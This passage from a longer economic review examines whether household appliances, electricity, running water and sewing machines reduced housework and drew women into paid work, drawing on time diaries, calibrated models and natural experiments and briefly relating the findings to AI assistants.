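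Vanek offered a social explanation for the long hours. A wife with a job visibly contributes money to the family, while a housewife's contribution is harder to see, so she may feel she has to show it by working long hours. If that is right, a technology that speeds up her work will not shorten her week, because long hours are part of her aim.

### Two histories of housework

The economist Valerie Ramey extended the record to the whole population in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009). She linked the early diary studies, each of which covered only some kinds of people, to the national surveys that began in 1965. She counted shopping and care as well as housework.

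Her method corrects for the shrinking share of housewives. It takes the average hours of each group, such as employed women, women without a job and employed men, and weights them by the group's share of the population in each year:

**average hours in a year = sum over all groups of (share of the population × average hours of the group)**

By this calculation, women aged 18 to 64 spent about six fewer hours a week on home production in 1965 than in 1900, and 12 fewer again by 2005. Men of the same ages spent about 13 more hours a week on it in 2005 than in 1900. Averaged over the entire population, time spent on home production increased slightly.

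The population average could rise, even though women's hours fell by more than men's rose, because the population grew older and households became smaller. In the 2025 ATUS, people aged 15 to 19 did about 1.2 hours of unpaid work a day, and those aged 65 to 74 did four. Cooking for five takes much less than five times as long as cooking for one, so the same number of people spend more time cooking when they live in smaller households.

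Adamopoulou and colleagues describe a much steeper decline, in which the average household's weekly time on meals, laundry and cleaning fell from 58 hours in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Greenwood had already used the same figures in his model of the appliance era with Seshadri and Yorukoglu. The three took them from *Pursuing Happiness* (1993) by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott.

| | Greenwood and co-authors | Ramey |
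|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Meals, laundry and cleaning | All home production, including shopping and care |
| Unit | A household | A person aged 18 to 64 |
| Weekly hours in 1900 | 58 | About 47 for women, 4 for men |
| Weekly hours at the end | 18 (in 1975) | About 29 for women, 17 for men (in 2005) |

Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks are counted. Appliances changed cooking, laundry and cleaning most, and families moved some of the saved time into work that the steep series leaves out. The table below uses the 2025 ATUS to show how much a narrow list of tasks can miss today. It adds up a week of unpaid work for one average man and one average woman.

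| Hours a week, 2025 | Man | Woman | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and washing up | 3.6 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| Cleaning, laundry and similar chores | 2.1 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Shopping, care, garden, repairs, paperwork and other unpaid work | 13.2 | 15.4 | 28.6 |
| **All unpaid work** | **18.8** | **27.4** | **46.3** |

One man and one woman together do just under 18 hours of housework a week on the narrow list of tasks and 46 on the broad one. Ramey's figures for the pair add up to about 51 hours in 1900 and 46 in 2005, a decline of only about a tenth.

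Shrinking households also exaggerate the decline in the steep series. The average American household had nearly five members in 1900 and about three in 1975. Per person, the drop from 58 to 18 hours becomes a drop from about 12 hours to about six, a decline of about half instead of more than two-thirds.

Diary evidence gives further reason to doubt both ends of the steep series, which puts a household's cooking, cleaning and laundry at 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1975. *Is Anyone Doing the Housework?* (2000), by Bianchi, Milkie and colleagues, uses national diaries to measure housework without shopping or childcare. It reports that women aged 25 to 64 did 30 hours a week in 1965, nearly 24 in 1975 and 17.5 in 1995. Most of those hours went to cooking, cleaning and laundry, so 18 hours for a whole household in 1975 looks too low. The 1900 figure looks too high, because it exceeds the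 52 hours that Vanek's housewives of the 1920s spent on all their household work. Households in 1900 may really have needed more time, since they had more members and about 98 percent of them washed their clothes on a scrub board. But nobody collected diaries from a representative sample in 1900 that could settle the question.

Ramey's series is weak for the same years. Her figures for 1900 rest on studies from the 1910s and later, which relied on women willing to keep records, many of them farm wives or well-educated women in towns. If gas stoves and running water had already shortened the housewife's week before the first of these studies, her series would miss at least part of the reduction. Her figures for 1900 could easily be off by a few hours, but an error large enough to bring them close to the steep series is hard to imagine, because her later figures come from national surveys,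 which show that men took on more and that shopping and care still fill much of the week.

Ramey's series is therefore the better guide to how much unpaid work people did, while the steep series shows the direction of change for the chores that appliances took over. The timing in Ramey's series matters most for the effect on jobs. Two-thirds of the decline in women's hours came after 1965, when the basic appliances were already common. Later inventions may have contributed. Microwave ovens entered homes in the 1970s, and Adamopoulou and colleagues report that their quality-adjusted price had fallen 60 percent by 1980. But many women were also taking jobs in those years and probably did less housework because they had less time for it.

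### Servants and rising standards

In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained why better equipment didn't shorten the housewife's week. She pointed out that a household had always needed the work of several people, and technology often replaced everyone's work except the wife's. In early America, men cut the firewood and children carried water. The iron stove saved men time because it burned much less wood than an open hearth. But it also let women cook with several pots at once, and families came to expect several dishes instead of one stew.

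In an earlier article, *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976), Cowan reported that the number of household servants also fell, from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. This left one servant for every 17 households, compared with one for every 11 in 1910. Middle-class wives took over the work with the help of the new machines. In Cowan's view, a housewife in 1950 could provide by herself a standard of health and cleanliness that had required three or four servants in 1850.

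Some work moved from businesses back to households. Commercial laundries washed many families' clothes until the electric washing machine made it practical to do the laundry at home again. Grocers had delivered food and doctors had visited the sick, but once families owned cars, women drove to the supermarket and took their children to the clinic. Shopping and driving are among the tasks that took up more time in the diaries.

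Servants were paid workers, so their departure changed labor supply in a way that housewives' diaries don't record. Most women who left domestic service, or never entered it, needed to earn a living and went into factories, shops and offices. Household appliances thus helped move some women from one kind of paid work to another, while their former employers did more unpaid work.

Cowan worked mainly from household manuals, advertisements, letters and censuses. These are good evidence of who did which task and how expectations changed, but they don't measure how many hours each change added. Her account also applies best to the middle class. Poorer families had never had servants, and for many of them a washing machine or a water tap removed heavy work without adding tasks a maid had once done. Rising standards also benefited them, since more washing meant cleaner clothes and fewer infections.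 A housewife whose hours stayed the same may have been much better off, with lighter work and a healthier family.

### Households with and without an appliance

A long series can't separate the effect of appliances from that of everything else that changed over the same decades. Comparing households in a single year avoids that problem. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004) did this in *Appliances and Their Impact*, using the 1997 Australian time use survey, which combined diaries with a list of the equipment in each home. Unlike the ATUS, it asked every adult in the household to keep a diary for two days, and it recorded what else people were doing during their main activity.

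Research has found that owning appliances such as a microwave oven, dishwasher or clothes dryer rarely reduced the time women spent on unpaid work and was sometimes associated with more of it. Owning them also hardly changed how women and men divided the work.

Part of the explanation may be that people with more housework buy more appliances. A family with four children is more likely to own a dryer than a childless couple, and it will do more laundry even with the dryer. The study controlled for factors such as household size and makeup, but it couldn't measure how much a family cared about clean clothes or home cooking. Someone who loves to cook may buy a freezer and a better oven and still spend longer in the kitchen than a neighbor who has neither. This biases the comparison against finding that appliances save time.

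The study also provides little evidence about the most important inventions, because by 1997 nearly every Australian home had electricity, running water and a washing machine, leaving almost no homes without them for comparison. Running water saves much more time than a dishwasher because it replaces trips to the well. The study is good evidence that adding one more device to a well-equipped home frees little time, and present-day AI assistants are closer to that case than to the arrival of running water. Comparisons of AI users with non-users in the coming ATUS data will also be hard to interpret, because people with a lot of paperwork have the most reason to ask a chatbot for help.

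### Leisure since 1965

In *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), the economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst combined five national diary surveys from 1965 to 2003 to study how people's use of time as a whole had changed. They held the mix of ages, education levels and family types constant, so that an aging or better-educated population wouldn't distort the trend, and they left out students and retired people.

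Leisure increased by about six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women, depending on the definition of leisure. The narrowest of the four definitions covers activities such as television, sports and seeing friends. The broader ones add sleep, meals and personal care, then childcare, and finally everything else that is neither paid work nor housework. Aguiar and Hurst compared the gain with five to ten additional weeks of vacation a year.

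Over those four decades, men gained leisure because they spent fewer hours on paid work, though they did somewhat more housework. Women did more paid work but still gained leisure because their housework fell by more than ten hours a week. If four to eight of those hours became leisure, they made up roughly a third to three-quarters of the decline in housework, and most of the rest could have gone to paid work.

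These figures depend on how researchers classify activities. Ramey reanalyzed the same diaries in *How Much Has Leisure Really Increased Since 1965?* and found a considerably smaller gain in leisure. Childcare is the most important doubtful case. It passes the third-party criterion, and parents recorded more of it in 2003 than in 1965, so the increase in leisure is larger if childcare counts as leisure than if it counts as work. The 1965 survey is also a weak baseline because it left out farm families and households in which nobody had a job.

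The diaries don't show why women's housework fell. Appliances, frozen food, smaller families, higher wages and husbands who did more could all have contributed, and none of the five surveys followed the same people over time. Aguiar and Hurst found that leisure grew most among less educated adults, whose wages had fallen behind those of graduates. By 2003, nearly all households in both groups could buy the same washing machines and microwave ovens, so a difference in equipment probably doesn't explain why their use of time changed so differently.

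## Calibrated models of the appliance era

Some economists have used calibrated models to estimate how many American wives would have taken jobs if household equipment had stayed as it was in 1900, a question time diaries can't answer. The economists describe a household's decisions in equations, choose the numbers in the equations to match known facts, and run the model with and without the new technology. The best-known model of this kind is in *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005).

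### A couple's two decisions

Every household in the model is a married couple. The husband always has a full-time job and the wife does all the housework. The couple decides whether to buy modern appliances, which come as a single package, and whether the wife should also take a job, which must be full-time.

Each adult has 112 waking hours a week, and a job takes 40 of them. Housework takes 58 hours a week without appliances and 18 with them, which are Lebergott's figures for 1900 and 1975. A wife who took a job without owning appliances would work 98 hours a week in total and have two waking hours a day to herself.

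The couple compares what her wage would buy with the free time they would lose. The equations make the percentage change in each matter, so the same 40-hour job costs a couple with appliances less than a couple without them:

| | Couple's free hours a week, wife at home | Couple's free hours a week, wife in a job | Free time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without appliances | 126 | 86 | 32% |
| With appliances | 166 | 126 | 24% |

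Women earned 48 percent as much as men in 1900 and 59 percent in 1980, so in the model a wife's job raised her family's earnings by those percentages. The rise in women's relative pay increased what a couple gained when the wife took a job, and appliances reduced what they gave up.

### Falling prices

Couples in the model decide when as well as whether to buy, because appliances get cheaper every year. Greenwood and his co-authors found that a quality-adjusted price index of eight products, measured in hours of work, fell by 10 percent a year. The decline was 12.8 percent for microwave ovens but only 5.7 percent for washing machines and dishwashers. The index also includes televisions and video recorders, which save no housework. The economists used a more cautious rate of 8.3 percent.

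Even at that rate, the price falls by a factor of about 765 over 80 years. At the start of the century, the package would have cost more than an average man could earn in his lifetime. By 1980 he could pay for it with about 264 hours of work. The price records that the economists plot begin around 1950, so they had to assume a rate of decline for the earlier decades.

At first nobody in the model buys appliances, and then rich couples buy them before poor ones. Wives tend to do more paid work when their families buy earlier. The model assumes that couples know all future prices, which the economists call "a heroic assumption."

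### Fitting the model to 1980

Some of the model's numbers come directly from data. The stock of appliances per person grew from $66 in 1925 to $528 in 1980, in constant dollars, so the economists assumed that a home with the new package produces eight times as much as before. The model therefore allows standards to rise greatly, but because it fixes the hours of housework in advance, higher standards never use up the time saved.

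The economists couldn't observe how much couples value home-produced goods compared with free time and things they buy. They chose these values, along with the 1980 price of the appliance package, so that the model matched that year's share of married women with jobs, about half, and its spending on appliances, about 0.45 percent of GDP. When they then removed the appliances and set women's relative pay to its 1900 level, no married woman in the model had a job, which is close to the actual 5 percent in 1900.

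The model's rise in participation from zero to 51 percent is therefore less impressive than it looks, since the economists chose the numbers to produce the second figure. The result for 1900 is more informative, as are the experiments in which they changed only one thing:

| What changes after 1900 | Married women working in 1980 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance prices and women's relative pay | 54% | 51% |
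| Appliance prices only | 40% | 28% |
| Women's relative pay only | 10% | 10% |

Appliances alone produce 28 of the 51 points, and better relative pay alone produces 10. The other 13 appear only when both change, because wives respond more to pay when they have less housework. Without appliances, raising women's pay from 45 to 65 percent of men's brings 20 percent of wives into work; with them, it raises the share who work from 22 to 61 percent.

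The result doesn't depend on jobs being indivisible. In a second version, wives can work any number of hours and couples can rent as much equipment as they like, and cheaper appliances still account for about half of the rise in participation. This version depends more on how easily machines can replace housework. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a household increases its use of machines relative to hours of housework when machines become one percent cheaper relative to time. The economists used 1.53, which lies between earlier estimates of 1.23 and 2.45. With a value below one, cheaper appliances would lead wives in the same model to do more housework and less paid work.

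### Did appliances save 40 hours?

The model assumes that appliances save 40 hours a week. The economists found few controlled studies of the time saved, and the only one they describe in detail is the laundry trial of 1945–46, in which electrical equipment saved about six hours on a load. Twelve farm wives took part, but the six-hour figure comes from only one of them, a Mrs. Verett. A pedometer showed that the distance she walked to wash and iron the load fell from about 6,300 feet to 665.

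*Engines of Liberation* notes in a footnote that Mrs. Verett used a gas-powered washing machine when she washed "by hand." Compared with the scrub boards that nearly all households used in 1900, the equipment probably saved even more time per load than the trial found. But she got an electric washer, a dryer, an iron and hot water all at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It also kept the load fixed, whereas families with washing machines washed more clothes. Even if a family did one such load a week and didn't wash more after getting a machine, laundry would account for only six of the 40 hours.

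The model's results depend heavily on how much time appliances saved. By Ramey's estimates, a man and a woman together did about 51 hours of unpaid work a week in 1900 and 46 in 2005. With these figures in the model's time budget, a wife's job would take 30 percent of the couple's free time in 1900 and 29 percent in 2005, and the main reason for wives to enter work would almost disappear. That comparison understates the effect of appliances, because Ramey's hours include child care and extra work that families chose to do once the basic chores became easier. A wife considering a job could have dropped some of that work. The hours a household has to spend on chores probably fell by much more than five a week, but by less than 40.

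### What the model can establish

The model shows that appliances could have brought a quarter or more of married women into paid work, if they saved as much time as Lebergott's figures suggest and couples weighed free time against earnings roughly as the model assumes. This answers the objection that washing machines and refrigerators were too minor to matter.

A calibrated model can't show that women took jobs because of household appliances. Economists who believed something else caused the change could build a model around that cause and fit it to the 1980 data just as well. Greenwood and his co-authors acknowledge that changing social norms and a shift from physical to mental work may also have mattered, and that the historical evidence may never be enough to measure each cause precisely. They argue that, whatever else changed, women couldn't have spent more time outside the home without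 the new equipment. Natural experiments can better test the effect of appliances because they compare places or families that gained a technology at different times.

### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is the rise in women's pay. In *Why Are Married Women Working So Much?* (2015), the economists Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ellen McGrattan modeled the years from 1950 to 1990. They concluded that small reductions in the wage gap between men and women could explain the large increase in married women's hours, and that improvements in household technology had too small an effect. Their model also matches the hours of single women, which hardly changed. Appliances saved time for single women too, but only couples can respond to a change in relative pay by shifting work between husband and wife.

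The timing is a problem for this explanation. Greenwood and colleagues point out that the wage gap barely narrowed between 1940 and 1980, while the share of women in work rose rapidly. The effects of wages and appliances are also hard to separate, because the same jobs could be attributed to either. Buttet and Dolar (2015), in *Einfluss des Preises von Haushaltsgeräten auf die Erwerbsbeteiligung von Frauen*, let appliance prices respond to supply and demand. When wages rise in their model, appliances become cheaper relative to pay, more families buy them, and more wives take jobs. In a numerical example, rising wages account for half of the increase in married women's participation between 1960 and 1970.

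Ngai and Petrongolo (2017), in *Gender Gaps and the Rise of the Service Economy*, looked instead at the jobs available to women. Between 1968 and 2008, services grew from 56 to 75 percent of work in the United States and accounted for the entire net increase in women's paid hours. Women had an advantage in these jobs, which required less physical strength. Services such as child care and restaurant meals also replaced unpaid work at home. Their model predicts one third of the rise in women's paid hours from 1970 to 2006, according to *How the rise of the service sector boosted the demand for women workers* (2017), a summary they wrote for LSE Business Review. A newer model by Ngai, Olivetti and Petrongolo (2024), in *Gendered Change*, predicts a quarter of the rise from 1950 to 2019.

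Ngai and Petrongolo almost reverse the appliance story. They assume that productivity grew more slowly at home than in the firms that offer the same services. In their model, families therefore do less for themselves and buy more. Women's housework falls and their employment rises in both accounts, so time diaries can't be used to tell which is right.

Neither account explains much of what happened before 1950, when married women's employment was already rising. *Gender Roles and Medical Progress* (Albanesi and Olivetti 2015) attributes that rise to motherhood becoming much less dangerous. In 1930, 673 American mothers died for every 100,000 live births, and about twenty times as many suffered some disability from pregnancy or childbirth. By 1960 the death rate had fallen to 37. The paper estimates that a woman lost more than a year of healthy life to the average pregnancy in 1930 and about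 a month in 1960. Infant formula also became 82 percent cheaper relative to wages between 1935 and 1960, so mothers no longer had to breastfeed through the day.

Between 1930 and 1960, labor force participation rose by 15 points among married white women aged 25 to 34 and by 28 points among those aged 35 to 54. The model produces increases of 6 and 17 points, about half of the total. If maternal health stays at its 1930 level, participation in the model falls by 7 and 9 points, because husbands' growing incomes reduced wives' need to earn.

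In the model, participation rises more by 1960 if the price of formula stays high than if it falls. Cheap formula made it easier to combine a job with a baby, but families responded by having more children, which kept some mothers at home. Formula therefore does more to explain the baby boom than the increase in employment.

Albanesi and Olivetti calibrated their model to match participation in 1930 but not its later growth, so this result is a better test than the 51 percent in the appliance model. Their estimate of lost health is less certain. They took the duration of the most common injury from the records of one British obstetrician and assumed that disability declined at the same rate as deaths. They also argue that appliances and the contraceptive pill came too late to explain the growth in employment in the 1930s.

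US regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960 and married women soon adopted it, but most young single women couldn't get it until state laws changed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) compared women across states and birth years and found that access to the pill made it easier for women to pursue long professional training and led them to marry later. Because the study uses real differences in access, it provides stronger evidence of cause than a calibrated model can. But it concerns the careers of college graduates and doesn't estimate how much of the rise in women's employment came from the pill.

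| Explanation | What the model covers | Share of the rise it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper appliances (Greenwood and colleagues) | Married women's participation, 1900–1980 | 28 of 51 points |
| Women's higher relative pay (Greenwood and colleagues) | The same | 10 of 51 points |
| Growth of services (LSE Business Review) | Women's paid hours, 1970–2006 | One third |
| Growth of services (Ngai and colleagues) | Women's paid hours, 1950–2019 | One quarter |
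| Better maternal health and infant formula (Albanesi and Olivetti) | Married white women's participation, 1930–1960 | About half |

These shares can't be added up or ranked because they cover different decades and different groups of women, and some measure participation while others measure hours. Several of the causes also reinforced each other. A woman who was healthy after giving birth, had a washing machine and could find an office job nearby might not have worked if any one of the three had been missing. Each model could then attribute her job entirely to its own cause, so adding the shares would count it more than once.

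### Cheaper appliances in Peru

The most recent study of this kind, *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez-Cabrera, 2026), examines Peru, where the records are much better because appliances spread within the last few decades. Peru made few appliances of its own and opened its economy to imports in the early 1990s. Between 1994 and 2017, the import prices of refrigerators and washing machines fell by more than 70 percent relative to average income, and imports of each grew tenfold.

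According to census data, the share of households with a washing machine rose from 8 percent in 1993 to 30 percent in 2017, and the share with a refrigerator rose from 27 to 49 percent. Over the same period, labor force participation among women aged 25 to 65 rose from 33 to 56 percent, while men's stayed just below 90 percent.

In a time use survey from 2010, women in homes with a refrigerator or washing machine spent 5.9 hours a day on chores and care, compared with 6.8 in homes without either. They were also about four percentage points more likely to be in the labor force. But families that can afford appliances differ in other ways, and a wife's wages may have paid for the refrigerator.

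The economists therefore compared regions. A washing machine is of little use without electricity and running water, and only some parts of Peru had them in 1993. In an earlier draft, Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025) found that women's participation grew about 17 points more in districts where everyone had both than in districts where nobody did. The difference was about 20 points for married women and 7 for single women, as one would expect if appliances had freed wives from housework.

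Men's participation also grew about 8 points more in the well-supplied districts, even though men did little housework before or after. Something other than appliances, such as faster economic growth, must have drawn people into work there. That other factor could also explain part of the increase among women, and the economists' controls for trade and earlier incomes evidently didn't remove its effect.

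To estimate the national effect, the economists built a model in which couples choose whether to buy appliances, much as in *Engines of Liberation*, and calibrated it to Peru before the price drop. They then cut appliance prices by 70 percent and left everything else unchanged. In the model, ownership rose by about 8 percentage points and women's participation by 2.2, just under a tenth of the actual increase. The 2025 draft reported increases of 10 and 4 points for a 75 percent price cut, so the estimate is sensitive to the details of the model.

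The effect on jobs is smaller than the effect on ownership, partly because some couples in the model buy a refrigerator or washing machine but the wife still stays at home. In the draft, women's wages also fall as more women look for work, which discourages others. Young couples respond most because they can use an appliance for decades, so the full effect takes years to appear. Similarly, in the census data, women aged 50 to 65 in well-supplied regions became slightly more likely to own appliances but no more likely to work.

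The Peruvian model's estimate of a tenth is much lower than the American model's 28 of 51 points, largely because the two models measure different things. The American model compares a world without modern equipment to one in which every household has it, and assumes the equipment saves 40 hours a week. The Peruvian model isolates the effect of falling prices at a time when a quarter of households already had a refrigerator. It leaves out the spread of electricity and running water after 1993, which allowed many more families to use appliances, so the economists thought their draft estimate was probably closer to a lower bound. For a new device in homes that already have water, power and basic machines, an effect of the Peruvian size is more plausible than one of the American size.

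## Natural experiments and trials with electricity, water and appliances

Because families that buy appliances differ from families that don't, some economists have looked for cases in which something outside the family determined who got a new technology. For example, a power company may run its lines across flat land first, or appliance prices may fall faster in one country than in another. In a few cases, researchers have assigned the technology by lottery. These studies provide the most direct evidence on whether labor-saving technology leads people to do more paid work, but their results conflict.

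Most of these studies rely on an instrument, a factor that changes how many people adopt a technology but affects their jobs in no other way. Suppose that power lines reach 50 of 100 flat villages and 30 of 100 steep ones, and that women's employment grows by two percentage points more in the flat villages. If slope affects jobs only through electricity, the 20 extra villages with power account for the whole difference, and electricity raises women's employment in a village by 2 ÷ 0.2, or ten percentage points. If the flat villages also have better roads, this estimate also includes jobs that came from the roads.

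### Cheaper appliances and working wives

Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008), in *Assessing the "Engines of Liberation"*, compared countries by the price of home appliances relative to other consumer prices. They found that women's participation in paid work increased substantially when appliances became cheaper, even after controlling for economic growth and government spending. They attributed 10 to 15 percent of the United Kingdom's increase between 1975 and 1999 to cheaper appliances, close to the one-tenth share in the Peruvian model.

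Women's employment could also affect the price of dishwashers, because a country with many employed women is a bigger market for them. The economists therefore used the general price of manufactured goods and the terms of trade (the price of a country's exports relative to its imports) as instruments. But cheap manufactured goods often come with factory closures and a shift toward services, the sector behind the growth in American women's paid hours, so some of the British women may have taken jobs because banks or hospitals were hiring.

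*The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* (Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer, 2010) uses records of individual wives from the 1960 and 1970 US censuses. According to the University of Notre Dame, the share of married women with jobs rose from 33 to 43 percent over that decade, and the share of households with washers, dryers and freezers rose from 11 to 28 percent. Because a wife's wages may have paid for her dryer, the paper uses the share of single women in her state who owned each appliance as an instrument for whether she owned it. Single women's purchases reflect local prices and conditions but don't depend on whether a particular wife has a job.

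In an earlier working paper, they attributed about a third of the decade's increase in working wives to appliances, but in the published abstract they claimed only that the evidence supports such an effect. A third of the ten-point increase is 3.3 points, and ownership rose by 17 points, so about one in five wives whose households acquired the machines would have taken a job because of them. The Peruvian model gives a slightly higher ratio, but for families buying some of the most basic appliances. One in five looks high for the United States, where 75 percent of homes with electricity already had a washing machine in 1952, according to figures cited in *Household Technology* (Cardia 2008). Many families in the 1960s were therefore adding a dryer or a freezer, which saves less work.

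The instrument may also pick up differences in attitudes toward working wives. Single women probably owned more appliances in prosperous states, where people may also have dropped their objections to working wives sooner. Single women's participation didn't rise in the 1960s, which makes a general boom in women's jobs an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a change that affected only wives.

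Steven Lugauer doubts that appliances shortened housework. He compares them to faster cars and planes, which have led people to travel farther rather than spend less time travelling. Appliances could still have helped wives take jobs by letting them do more of the chores outside office hours. With a dryer, a woman can do the laundry at nine in the evening in any weather, and with a freezer she can shop once a week.

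### Power lines in rural South Africa

After apartheid ended in 1994, South Africa's electricity utility, Eskom, committed to connecting 300,000 homes a year and paid for the connections. *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman 2011) covers 1,816 communities in rural KwaZulu-Natal, a province where almost 80 percent of households cooked with wood. A fifth of the communities got power between 1996 and 2001. Only about 7 percent of women there had jobs.

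In a simple comparison, women's employment changed by about the same amount in communities with and without new power lines, while men's fell by 1.7 percentage points more in communities that got them. Eskom had built its older network for white towns and commercial farms, and the areas closest to it were losing jobs for other reasons. Dinkelman therefore used the slope of the land as an instrument for electrification, because laying power lines costs more on steep ground.

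A community on land ten degrees steeper was about 8 points less likely to get power, and women's employment there grew by about 0.7 points less. Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly the effect Dinkelman reports, which is that getting power raises women's employment by 9 to 9.5 points. That would more than double the number of women with jobs. In the median community without power, which had 264 women, 23 more would be working. The margin of error runs from 5 to 35 points. An earlier draft, Dinkelman (2008), estimated 13.5 points.

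Dividing by 0.08 multiplies any error by about twelve. If flat land raised women's employment by 0.35 percentage points in some other way, the true effect of electricity would be half the estimate. To check for this, Dinkelman looked at 373 communities that already had power before 1996. Slope made almost no difference to job growth there, as one would expect if it affected jobs only through new power lines.

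Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020), in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*, reanalyzed the data and found that slope affected employment even in areas without electricity, where it should have had no effect. They also found that slope influenced the road network and predicted electrification too weakly to support the published estimates. Their criticism leaves the size of electricity's effect on employment unknown, but it doesn't show that there was no effect.

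Even if women's employment did rise, freed time may not be the reason. Dinkelman had no time diaries. Among communities that got power because of their flatter land, the share of households cooking with wood fell by 27 percentage points, which probably saved women many trips to collect it. Women's wages also seem to have fallen where electricity spread, as they would if more women were looking for work. But electricity also allows people to earn money at home, such as by charging phones or cooking for customers. Men's employment rose by an estimated 3.5 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the effect on women. Since women did most of the cooking, an equal effect on men would suggest a cause other than lighter housework.

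Migration also complicates the result, because some of the jobs may have gone to newcomers. The adult population grew by 17 percent more in communities with new power lines than in the others, and Dinkelman found signs that people with a high school education were moving to the flatter areas or staying there.

*Rural electrification, gender and the labor market* (2018) studies households in India and South Africa and reports that electricity raised the annual incomes of men and women in paid work in both countries. The study matched homes with electricity to similar homes without it and followed changes over time. Matching can't correct for differences the surveys didn't record, such as ambition or having a relative in town. Higher pay for people who already have jobs also doesn't show that more people have jobs.

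### Refrigerators, bathrooms and water taps

Cardia compared more than 3,000 US counties between 1940 and 1950, a decade in which the share of homes with a modern refrigerator rose from 44 to 80 percent. The share with a private bath or shower rose more slowly, from 59 to 72 percent. A bath doesn't save much work in itself, but homes that had one usually also had a flush toilet and running water.

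Women's participation in the labor force rose more in counties where more homes gained a bathroom, but outside the South it didn't rise more where more homes gained a refrigerator. Cardia thinks refrigerators mattered less because families already had substitutes for them, such as iceboxes, canned food and daily milk deliveries, but had no comparable substitute for running water. Refrigerators did go along with more women working in the South, where the weather was hotter and ice and shops may have been farther away.

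One of Cardia's instruments for bathrooms was a county's urban density in 1930, because cities had built water and sewer systems early. But cities also had more offices, which were hiring many women. Cardia thinks demand for clerical workers and changing norms contributed more than plumbing to the growth of women's office jobs. The study is therefore stronger evidence that refrigerators had little effect than that bathrooms had a large one.

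Devoto, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested running water more directly in *Happiness on Tap*, a trial in Tangier, Morocco. They helped randomly chosen households apply for a loan to connect their homes to the water main. Sixty-nine percent of these households got a connection, compared with 10 percent of the others. People with a tap at home spent less time fetching water, but they used the time for leisure and seeing friends, and didn't do more paid work. They also had fewer arguments about water with neighbors and relatives, and said they were happier.

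Because a lottery determined who got help, differences in wealth or taste can't explain the result. But the families in the trial had been using public taps in the city, so a tap at home saved them less time than it would save a family that walks to a distant well. Women in Moroccan cities also had few chances of paid work, so we can't tell from the trial whether women with good job prospects would have used the time in the same way.

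Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, ran a similar lottery in western Kenya, offering households in randomly chosen communities a free or discounted connection to the electricity grid. Nearly all accepted a free connection, but far fewer would pay even part of the price. The connected households used very little electricity, and the economists found no meaningful effect on their economic situation, health or education over the next few years.

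Few of these families could afford appliances that would have saved much housework, so the Kenyan trial is mostly evidence about electric light and phone charging, and only weak evidence against an effect of washing machines. Still, it shows that a grid connection alone doesn't bring the changes that richer countries went through, and it makes the large estimate for South Africa harder to believe.

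Both trials may have ended too early to capture effects on the next generation, which a trial lasting only two or three years could not detect. In *The short-run and long-run effects of household technological change* (2013), the economist Joshua Lewis modeled families that acquire modern equipment. A mother in his model may or may not take a job, but the family invests more in its daughters' education, and the daughters are more likely to work as adults. Lewis examined this idea using the different dates at which American counties got electricity.

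### When the job paid for the appliance

An outside event that changes women's employment can also show whether jobs lead households to buy appliances. During the Second World War, about 16 million Americans served in the armed forces, and new war factories hired many women. The economists Gautam Bose, Tarun Jain and Sarah Walker compared US counties with and without such factories, as they describe in an article for Ideas for India. Women's employment rose more in counties with the factories, and households there later owned more refrigerators and washing machines. When the share of women with jobs was 6 percentage points higher, appliance ownership was about 7 points higher.

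They argue that a job gave a woman the money to buy a washing machine and a stronger reason to want one, because she had less time for housework. Her own income may also have given her more say in what the family bought. They call appliances "not the 'engines' but rather the fruits of liberation." They also found that households bought more appliances in counties where domestic help had become scarcer. The share of employed American women who worked as domestic servants fell from about 18 percent in 1930 to 8 percent in 1960.

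The economists wrote for Indian readers because women's participation in India had fallen despite strong economic growth, but their evidence is entirely American. The factories also employed men and made whole counties richer, and families in richer counties would have bought more refrigerators even if no wife had worked. The results show that jobs probably led to appliance purchases, but they don't rule out an effect in the other direction. A woman might have taken a factory job in 1943, bought a washing machine because of it, and still been working in 1950 only because she no longer had to wash by hand.

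Munro raises a more basic objection in *Reconsidering the relationship between home appliance ownership and married women's labor supply*, which uses Brazilian data from 1991 to 2010. Munro argues that economists have mostly treated whether employment leads to appliance ownership, or the reverse, as a statistical problem and have paid little attention to feminist research on housework. Most of the studies above assume, without measuring it, that owning an appliance reduces the work a wife has to do. Cowan's history and the Australian diaries give reasons to doubt this.

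### The sewing machine at home and in the factory

The sewing machine reached American homes long before electricity did, and factories used it too. In 1860 Godey's Lady's Book, then the most widely read American women's magazine, calculated that sewing a man's shirt by hand took 20,620 stitches and 14 hours and 26 minutes, according to the blog Conversable Economist. According to *Liberation Technology* (Ager and Coluccia, 2026), the machine cut stitching time by 80 percent, which would bring the shirt below three hours. Annual sales rose from 45,000 in 1865 to 570,000 in 1879, and by then about half of all households owned a machine.

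Philipp Ager and Davide Coluccia separated the effect of sewing machines in factories from their effect at home in 302 Massachusetts towns. To measure factory use, they calculated the share of each town's workers in 1860 who were in industries that later adopted the machine, such as shoes and clothing. To measure home use, they searched old business directories for the year the first shop selling sewing machines opened in each town. They also linked the census records of about 100,000 women across several decades and grouped the women by their household's wealth in 1860.

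The results for women who were still girls when the machine arrived depended on how wealthy their families were:

| | Town's industries adopted the machine | Shop sold the machine to households |
|---|---|---|
| **Poorer families** | More paid work, less marriage, fewer children | More paid work, no clear change in number of children |
| **Richer families** | No clear change | Less paid work, more marriage, more children |

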